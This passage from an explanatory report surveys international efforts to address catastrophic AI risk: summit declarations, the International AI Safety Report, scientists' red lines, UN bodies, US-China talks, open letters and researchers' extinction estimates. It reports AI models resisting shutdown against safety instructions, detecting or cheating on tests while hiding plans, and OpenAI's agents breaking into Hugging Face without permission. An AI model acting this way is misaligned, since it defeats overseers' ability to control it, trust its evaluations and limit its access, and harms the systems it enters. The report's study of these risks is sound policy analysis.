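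### The summit texts compared

Governments agreed on two texts in Seoul. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the declaration (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Ministers used stronger wording in their statement (AI Seoul Summit, *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, 2024). The last column includes promises that governments and companies made alongside the main texts.

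| Summit | Participants | Signatories | Strongest phrase on severe harm | Concrete commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | 100 to 150 people (counts differ) | 28 countries and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Support for a scientific report and for a research network; plans for governments to test new models |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | About 30 governments, partly online | Declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministerial statement: 27 countries and the EU | "severe risks", including AI able to "evade human oversight" | Work on shared risk thresholds; a network of safety institutes; 16 companies' promise to publish safety frameworks and stop if risks are too high |
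| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Over 1,000 people from more than 100 countries | 57 countries and several organisations | None; the nearest is "the risks of AI to information integrity" | A platform for public interest AI; observatories for AI's effects on energy and jobs |
| New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | 600,000 recorded | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | None; the nearest is "potential security aspects" | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools, examples of AI use and research; guidelines on reskilling and energy use |

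The number of signatories grew as the wording on severe harm became weaker, but this doesn't prove one caused the other, because the hosts also invited more countries. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, so at least some developing countries were willing to sign a warning.

The Bletchley and New Delhi texts are the only ones of these that both the United States and China signed. China did not sign the Seoul agreements, and the United States did not sign the Paris statement. At Bletchley the two countries agreed that catastrophe was possible but committed to little action to prevent it. In New Delhi they did not agree on any danger or take on any obligation.

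### What explains the change

France and India could drop the subject because hosts were free to set the agenda. Velasco and colleagues, who studied the summit series in January 2025, found that each summit's main focus had largely followed the host's national priorities. Britain had officials who specialised in the safety of advanced AI and wanted a summit about it. Velasco and colleagues warned that later hosts might not have the same expertise. The hosts' freedom doesn't explain why France and India wanted to drop the subject.

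Investment was an obvious motive, particularly for France. The day before the summit opened, Macron announced €109 billion in private investment in French AI infrastructure, and at the summit European companies pledged another €150 billion. In the United States, OpenAI had just announced its $500 billion Stargate project. According to Transformer, participants sat through endless promotion of French start-ups such as Mistral. India had similar ambitions. Singh said one of its three goals was "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world".

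Competition for investment explains why France wanted to show off its AI industry better than it explains why the organisers ridiculed the risk. A government trying to attract AI companies has little reason to discuss at a summit whether their products might cause a disaster, but the companies were discussing that risk themselves. While ministers in Paris celebrated new investment, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind warned that AGI could arrive within five years and that society needed more time to prepare. Investors knew about such warnings and invested anyway.

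The change of government in Washington is a weaker explanation for the Paris agenda, because Dennis and colleagues described the five tracks while the Trump administration was still "incoming". It probably mattered more in New Delhi, where governments signed a text that mentions neither existential risk nor the United Nations and treats the environment mainly as a matter of energy-efficient AI. The text avoids the objections that Torchio attributes to the Americans in Paris. Any host that wanted an American signature in 2026 had good reason to leave catastrophic risk out.

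Countries that had been absent from the first two summits also had different priorities. According to Transformer, most developing countries worry more about getting access to AI than about losing control of it. The consultations before the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, provide some evidence for this. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. The groups chose whether to respond, and "safety" covers much more than catastrophe, but the result suggests that a summit open to most governments will tend to spend its time on access.

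The safety community may be partly responsible for this difference. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, told Transformer that the field "historically has not done a good job" of including the global south. People who have been left out of discussions about a risk are less likely to prioritize it.

The hosts' economic aims seem to best explain why the Paris summit gave catastrophic risk less room. In New Delhi, the preferences of a much larger membership and the need to keep the United States' support probably mattered as much as the hosts' economic aims.

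### Whether the series lost its purpose

Critics who think the series strayed from its purpose can point out that nobody in Paris or New Delhi made promises comparable to those made in Seoul, although AI had become much more capable. The organisers also left the companies' frameworks out of the Paris programme, and so gave up the series' main way of checking whether anyone had kept their promises. In its earlier commentary on what would come after Paris, RUSI accused the summit of "boosterism".

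Lucia Velasco of Oxford, lead author of the January 2025 study, also doubts that governments can discuss the most sensitive dangers in a very large group. She asked in Transformer why an AI superpower would talk about national security with a country that has no advanced AI industry. The UN and other bodies already offer every country a place to discuss the benefits of AI, but no forum except the summits focused on the most capable systems with both the United States and China present.

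One argument for a wider agenda is that AI will affect people in every country, while only 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. Most of the others have no influence over the companies that build frontier models but will live with the consequences, so they have a good claim to help set the agenda. Jobs, energy use and access to computing power are also real problems, and governments can act on them without first agreeing on how likely extinction is. The signatories in Paris said theirs was the first summit to discuss AI and energy.

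A wide agenda may even help safety in the long run. The RUSI commentary, though very critical of Paris, points to a 1955 meeting in Geneva where governments shared technical knowledge about civilian nuclear power. That meeting drew attention to nuclear safety and helped create an international forum at the height of the Cold War. In New Delhi, the South African researcher Rachel Adams and several partner organisations planned to launch a Global South Research Network on AI Safety, which would have been harder at a small closed meeting. One governance expert told Transformer that simply keeping the summit series going was valuable, because governments would be grateful to have it if "something bad happens in the world".

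The claim that wider summits are more legitimate is fairly strong if it means more governments take part, but weaker if it means ordinary people have more influence. Alanoca and Okolo, who wanted a less Western series of summits, complain that the New Delhi organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the heads of the big technology companies appeared. The summit also overlapped with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Its only all-women panel, where the social scientist Alondra Nelson raised these complaints, was the last session on the last day, in a distant room.

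The two judgements are less opposed than they sound. A wider agenda made it easier for the organisers to neglect catastrophic risk, but it did not force them to. France could have kept its five tracks and still given the scientists an hour on the main stage and asked the companies about their frameworks.

### Hosts, guest lists and the missing secretariat

Velasco and colleagues wrote their January 2025 study for the governments planning future summits. Organisers of earlier summits took part in a workshop for it, and its 30 authors include researchers from Google DeepMind and several Chinese institutes. They identify three features of the summit series that leave its agenda open to sudden change.

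Governments have no agreed procedure for choosing hosts, so a country may have little time to prepare and no obligation to continue its predecessor's work. The host also decides whom to invite. A short guest list makes firm agreements easier but makes the summit look like a rich countries' club, while a long one gives it more legitimacy but tends to produce vaguer texts. The series also has no permanent secretariat to keep records, follow up on promises and brief the next host, so if a new host is not interested in an old promise, it is nobody's job to raise it. This happened to the companies' frameworks in Paris, a few weeks after the study came out.

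The loose arrangement also has advantages. A president or prime minister will put more effort into a summit they can shape, and that effort helped to bring other leaders and company heads to the table. Strict rules might have made the series more consistent and less important. Velasco and colleagues therefore suggest a compromise:

- Split the summit into two tracks. A core group of leading AI countries would deal with the governance and safety of advanced AI, with the main companies taking part, perhaps as observers. A much larger group would discuss how AI can serve the public.
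- Let a committee of core members set the agenda for the first track over several years, and leave the second track to the host.
- Choose hosts two years ahead, rotating between regions, with core countries in each region bidding for the role. Past, present and future hosts would work together.
- Keep a small team in place from one summit to the next, alongside staff whom the host appoints.
- Hold a summit every year, with smaller meetings of ministers and technical experts in between.

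Under this plan, France could have held its discussions of culture and jobs but could not have dropped catastrophic risk. The study's tentative list for the core group has 15 countries and the EU, but no country from Africa or Latin America. Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which were all at Bletchley, would move to the second track. Velasco and colleagues accept that choosing members fairly would be hard and that a selective group would attract criticism. They also acknowledge that no structure can replace political will. Even if a core group that included the Trump administration had met in 2025, it might have agreed on nothing about existential risk.

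When Velasco and colleagues published an update on 15 July 2026, the series still depended on informal arrangements, agendas chosen by hosts and an improvised secretariat. They again recommended two tracks and a more durable secretariat, so that greater public involvement would not displace work on frontier AI. Governments had made some progress by announcing hosts through 2028.

### Geneva, 2027

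Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Alanoca and Okolo want its organisers to give civil society groups a part in designing the agenda, choose dates that suit more of the world, and help people who cannot easily get a visa or afford one of the world's most expensive cities. In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and non-profits, has promised to offer the Swiss hosts recommendations and to track what governments and companies have done about their earlier summit commitments. A secretariat would normally do some of this work, but Partnership on AI has no authority to demand answers.

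The Oxford update came out shortly before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so its case for a track on frontier AI does not rest on that incident. The break-in gives the Swiss organisers a concrete example of AI systems acting without permission, which neither France nor India had. It also makes Singh's argument from two quiet years harder to repeat. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion among policy specialists on 23 July, a few days after the disclosure. Participants saw growing agreement between international forums about the risks of AI, but attributed it to the major scientific reports, not to the break-in. Under the present arrangements, the Swiss government will largely decide whether loss of control gets more room in 2027.

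## Where else have scientists and diplomats discussed the risk?

Outside the summit series, scientists and diplomats have discussed the risk in an international scientific report, at private meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, at the United Nations, and in talks between the US and Chinese governments. The bluntest warnings have come from people who cannot compel governments to act. The United States and China, which have the most influence over frontier AI, have agreed mainly to talk and to warn each other about serious incidents.

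### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley Park, governments backed a scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Foxxe Labs' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a commentary with the same title as the latest edition, says that 29 nations, the UN, the EU, the OECD and more than 100 experts back the report. Governments and these organisations nominate people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The writers decide the final text, so a government cannot remove a passage it dislikes.

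That independence made it possible to mention extinction, a word missing from the Bletchley Declaration. The January 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), attributes to "some experts" the view that loss of control could end in "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity", but does not endorse it. It reports that other experts consider loss of control implausible, and that a third group thinks it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

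The usual scenario for losing control of AI requires systems to have abilities far beyond those of 2025 and to use them against human wishes, either by design or because of a technical fault. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that people might passively hand over control even if no system tries to take it. It quotes the safety report's finding of a broad consensus that the AI of the time was not capable enough to pose this risk, though experts disagreed about what would come next.

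In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that abilities that could undermine human control, including the ability to automate AI research, had improved in tests. Some models could detect when they were being tested, or cheat on a test and hide their plans to do so. Even so, the report concluded that there was too little evidence to determine whether these abilities and tendencies would grow into a risk of losing control.

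This gap in the evidence largely explains why they give no probability of extinction. That would depend on how likely AI is to gain the necessary abilities, how likely it is to use them, whether safeguards would fail, and whether people would survive the result. They could not reliably estimate the first two. The last step is not certain either, since the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), points out that even an irreversible loss of control need not be catastrophic. The interim edition also says that expert opinion could offer some guidance but "cannot replace research".

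Leaving out a number is defensible because the available ones are mostly guesses. But it makes the report less useful to a government deciding how much to spend on the problem, since a range from "implausible" to "likely" covers almost every possible answer. The report could have included the survey results, labelled as opinion. Readers can compare editions and see that the worrying abilities have grown, but not how large the danger is.

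### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Chinese and Western scientists met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. The series is a form of track II diplomacy, in which people from rival countries talk without representing their governments. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of such events, focuses on dialogues like this one, where mainly technical experts from at least the United States and China discuss catastrophic or existential risks.

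Participants at Ditchley included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, quotes Bengio calling on developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach" before training or releasing a system. Russell said that developers who couldn't do this should not build the system. This would reverse the usual burden of proof, an idea participants at Bletchley put off to later meetings.

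The scientists met again in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, they warned that unsafe AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to gain undue power or influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
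- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, were among the signatories. The list's weakness is that someone has to decide when a system has crossed a line. OpenAI's models came close to crossing the fourth line when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but people could argue about whether the damage was "serious", and nobody had the authority to decide.

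At a third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists tried to fill this gap. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes three days of work on how to enforce the Beijing lines. The participants called for emergency preparations, independent research on verifying AI safety, and a framework requiring developers to show their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross the lines. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, they suggested that an international body could set the standards and countries could refuse market access to anyone who ignored them. Hinton and Yao also attended a fourth meeting, on AI whose goals differ from people's, in Shanghai in July 2025 (listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*).

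The dialogues have had little visible effect on official policy. The clearest sign of influence is in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, where ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The organisers have an interest in reporting a warm reception, and the officials may have just been polite.

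Two months later in Seoul, 27 nations named severe risks that overlap with the Beijing red lines. But British officials had been discussing the same dangers since Bletchley, and China was not one of the 27. Private meetings can influence officials who never cite them, so the lack of a visible effect is only weak evidence that there was none.

### The United Nations

The Security Council first met to discuss AI in July 2023, four months before Bletchley. According to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. China's concern was losing control of AI, whereas the United States was worried about other governments having too much control over it.

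The council heard much stronger warnings on 23 September 2026, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Bengio addressed it. Amodei said AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it badly, and named misuse and loss of control as the main dangers. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) lists his three proposals: narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons; better evaluation methods; and common global standards for testing models.

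OpenAI's agents had attacked Delangue's company, Hugging Face, but he was the least alarmed of the company heads. He thought the greatest danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI, and he objected to "fear-based narratives". His experience gives his view some weight, although Hugging Face's business is sharing open models, which he recommended as part of the solution. Bengio also challenged the other companies' position, but from the opposite side to Delangue. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he told the council the race between the companies was "not a law of nature" but something they had chosen.

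The Security Council is in principle the most powerful of these forums, because it can pass resolutions that bind every UN member. But a resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto it. The day before the meeting, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Binding limits on American companies therefore had almost no chance of passing.

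The General Assembly created two other bodies in a 2025 resolution. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 on the Secretary-General's recommendation. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries (Shein, 2026, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*). Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Members do not represent their governments, and they include doctors, economists and a philosopher as well as computer scientists.

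The panel wrote its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in about six weeks and published it on 1 July. The executive summary warns that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing the risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel points out that no reliable way exists to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that some have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. Like the safety report, the panel's report does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

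The chairs' language was stronger than the summary's. In the United Nations (2026) press release, Ressa described the risks to societies, security and "our species" as too high. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the launch briefing, Bengio said that some people in AI companies thought AI could be improving itself within 18 months to two years. He had no view on whether they were right, but warned that "we're not ready".

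A reporter asked whether the panel should recommend policies, since decades of describing climate change had not been enough to stop it. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and distort the evidence, as he thought had happened to some extent with summaries by the UN's climate panel. Ressa added that a report without recommendations could be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila. Leaving out recommendations makes sense only if some other body then makes the decisions.

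That task falls to the other new body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members can take part, along with companies, academics and civil society groups (Fudan University, 2026). The Dialogue aims to find policies that governments agree on, but it cannot require them to adopt any. Unlike the summit series, it has a joint secretariat, drawn from four UN offices and agencies. The next session is scheduled for May 2027 in New York (United Nations, 2026), and the panel plans to publish its first full report that year.

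### Talks between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and its spokesman kept calling the talks an AI dialogue. The American name is therefore not evidence that either government expects superintelligence soon.

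The incident channel is the most practical part of the agreement, but InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not specify when it would open, which incidents would count or what information each side would share. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, for example, Washington could warn Beijing only if the company had told Washington first and both governments had agreed that such an attack was serious enough to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report incidents.

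The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a somewhat broader agenda on 10 November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he also said neither side should have illusions about their differences. Six days later, the US government restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected.

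Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", without explaining what they are. That claim is uncertain, because The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* mentions only a pledge of greater cooperation on AI and no major breakthrough, and the White House had not yet published its own account. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate round of talks planned for November.

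### How the rules affect the wording

| Forum | Who chooses the participants | Must they reach consensus? | Must anyone act on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and his team choose writers; governments nominate advisers | No, the writers can describe disagreements | No |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | The organisers | Only those who sign a statement | No |
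| UN Security Council | Member states sit by right or election; the council invites speakers | No, but a resolution needs nine votes and no veto | Only on a binding resolution, not a briefing |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | Broad consensus | No |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments send their own delegates | No, but its aim is to find agreement | No |
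| American–Chinese dialogue | The two governments | Yes, for any joint step | The two governments, but only politically |

The Beijing scientists could write about existential risk "within our lifetimes" because the organisers had invited people who took it seriously, and anyone who disagreed could decline to sign. Their statement is good evidence that prominent Chinese and Western scientists share this fear, but not that most researchers in China or the West do. Speakers at the Security Council had even more freedom, since they didn't need anyone else to agree to their words.

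On the UN panel, by contrast, the need for consensus probably removed some of the stronger warnings. Ressa told reporters that 40 scientists who have to agree "don't drift toward the most alarming claim", and she called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". But its disclaimer allows members to disagree with individual points, so the report isn't quite a minimum that everyone accepts. The word "may" in its warning about catastrophic outcomes also made agreement easier, because it doesn't commit members to a particular probability.

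The safety report did not have to settle such disagreements, so it could mention extinction alongside the view that loss of control is implausible. This tells readers more about what experts think than a compromise sentence would, though it makes a weaker headline. American and Chinese officials can avoid the question of whether AI could kill everyone, because they only need to agree on which incidents to report. That makes cooperation easier but gives them little reason to put the worst case in writing.

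These forums are also less independent of one another than they appear. Bengio leads the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel, took part in the scientists' dialogues and addressed the Security Council. His colleagues had their own views, and the UN panel covered far more than loss of control. But the similar warnings from these four places partly reflect one scientist's work, so they are weaker evidence of wide agreement than warnings from four separate groups would be.

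## What have experts told the public directly, in open letters and resignations?

Bengio and many other scientists from these forums have also appealed directly to the public. Since March 2023, AI experts have signed four main statements. The first asks companies to pause, the second only asks the world to take extinction seriously, the third demands a ban on superintelligence, and the fourth asks the US government to help prepare for a slowdown. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and employees of the leading AI companies began telling the public how likely they thought AI was to kill everyone.

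### The four statements

| Statement | Demand | Signatories | Signatures | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Researchers, executives and the public | 31,810 by August 2026 | Companies carried on, and no government imposed a moratorium |
| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction as "a global priority" | Company heads, AI professors, and specialists in other global threats | Over 350 at launch | Britain referred to it when announcing the Bletchley summit |
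| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | AI scientists, Nobel laureates, politicians, clergy, celebrities and the public | Over 700 at launch, 134,015 by August 2026 | A US senator proposed a ban |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for developing the means to slow AI development | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,134 on the first day, 1,324 by 2 August | OpenAI endorsed it; the US treasury secretary ruled out a pause |

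The totals are not directly comparable. Members of the public could add their names to the first and third statements online, while the Center for AI Safety confirmed each name on its statement by email or personal contact.

Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) makes the most immediate demand. The signatories want a pause that outsiders can verify, and a government moratorium if companies don't act quickly. During the pause, companies would write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. The signatories quote OpenAI's view that developers might one day need to limit how fast they scale up their models, and reply, "That point is now." The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on sale.

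Silicon Valley did not heed the letter's call for a pause, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). A year after the letter, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, still credited it with starting a global debate about whether to halt giant AI experiments (*The Pause Letter*, 2024).

### Why one sentence attracted the company heads

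Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei did not sign the pause letter. Two months later, all three signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). They were most likely willing to sign the statement because it committed them to nothing, while a pause would have stopped their companies from training their next models.

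The sentence also leaves open what anyone should do about the risk. A person who wants to halt AI development can sign it, and so can one who thinks a careful company should build powerful AI before a careless one does. The organisers wanted this breadth, and a news report carried by TechYes says they kept the statement to 22 words to avoid disagreement among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text would help them do so. The organisers also wanted each worried expert to know how many others were worried.

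Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the first signatories. They included Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, and professors from Chinese universities. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war probably helped attract specialists in those subjects. In a post titled *Statement on AI Extinction*, supporters hoped that the statement would make the subject more acceptable in public debate. It probably did, but governments could respond in almost any way, and they chose a summit and a scientific report over limits on what companies may build.

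### From a ban to preparations for a slowdown

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand, asking governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which does not yet exist. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories want the prohibition to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". Stuart Russell, who signed, called this "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. However, AI researchers disagree so widely about the danger that scientific consensus could take decades, so the proposal might work much like a ban in practice.

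The signatories were an unusually varied group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and several evangelical leaders. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 names at the launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later reported over 50,000. The names the institute publicised do not include the head of any leading AI company. Senator Bernie Sanders has since proposed his own ban in Congress, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

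The people missing from that list signed *Pacing the Frontier*. All the signatories work at companies developing frontier AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) lists Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind among them. Willison (2026) adds Ilya Sutskever. The signatories worry most about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control.

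The signatories say the world lacks the tools to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and want the US government to support an international effort to develop them. One such tool would verify that competitors had slowed down, because a company that slows alone risks falling behind less cautious ones. The signatories want to be able to slow down later, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Like the extinction statement, the letter let executives express serious concern without requiring anything of their companies yet.

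OpenAI supported the idea in a company statement but placed the need for a slowdown "at some point in the future", as quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Altman said in a podcast that companies might have to slow AI development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Trump administration was less receptive. In September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause" because China would not, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

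### Coxon's resignation

Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had escaped from tests or gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

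Coxon resigned two days later. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes his criticism of each company. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

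His other remarks were more qualified than the sentence that made the headlines. He told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because today's models are not intelligent enough to outsmart humanity. He fears a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but expected that pressure to win the race would make companies cut corners. He suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

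Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. He agreed that current models are not an extinction threat, but said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to produce one. That admission may be more informative than the percentage, because someone in Hubinger's position should know whether his company has a plan.

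Others soon supported them. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, over 72 hours. It reports that Hinton told the BBC a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability to give "literal extinction" but found the pace of development terrifying.

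Paul Christiano, who according to Chivers wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon resigned. He expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and wrote that "most people could die" if that happened. His prediction is conditional, and its worst outcome falls short of extinction.

The following weekend, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for slower AI development (TimesLIVE, *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity*, 2026). At the end of the month, prominent researchers warned that the world was not ready for AI that rapidly improves itself (Olson, *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*, 2026).

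### Interviews and estimates that followed

After Coxon's resignation, the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk.

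Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* points out that the interviewees did not offer a shared solution. Irving disagrees with one assumption behind *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Czech site SMARTmania, he thinks companies exaggerate how much they need one another's agreement and could simply stop on their own.

In October Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, told a conference in India that there was roughly a one-in-three chance of AI causing extinction or catastrophically derailing civilisation. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that he called this an intuitive judgement, not the result of a model. He also thought that making AI trustworthy was a solvable scientific problem. He wants governments to license the largest training runs, give independent auditors access to advanced systems and require companies to report possible losses of control.

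Christiano gave another one-in-three estimate in November, but for a different event. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks that without a slowdown there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This estimate of AI's capability does not give the chance that AI would overthrow the government or that people would die.

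| Person | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Human extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Human extinction | Not given | 10% is "reasonable"; 10–20% earlier |
| Neel Nanda | Human extinction | Not given | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Human extinction | Not given | About 50% |
| Alex Turner | Extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation | Not given | About 33% |
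| Dario Amodei (2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | 25% |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One year, without a slowdown | About 33% |

Since the estimates cover different outcomes and mostly have no date, an average of them would be meaningless.

Axios reported on 24 November, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies' most capable internal models are safe to release (summarised in Parekh 2026, *AI*). A model can be too dangerous to release without posing a risk of extinction, for example because it is skilled at hacking.

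### Whether the warnings are marketing

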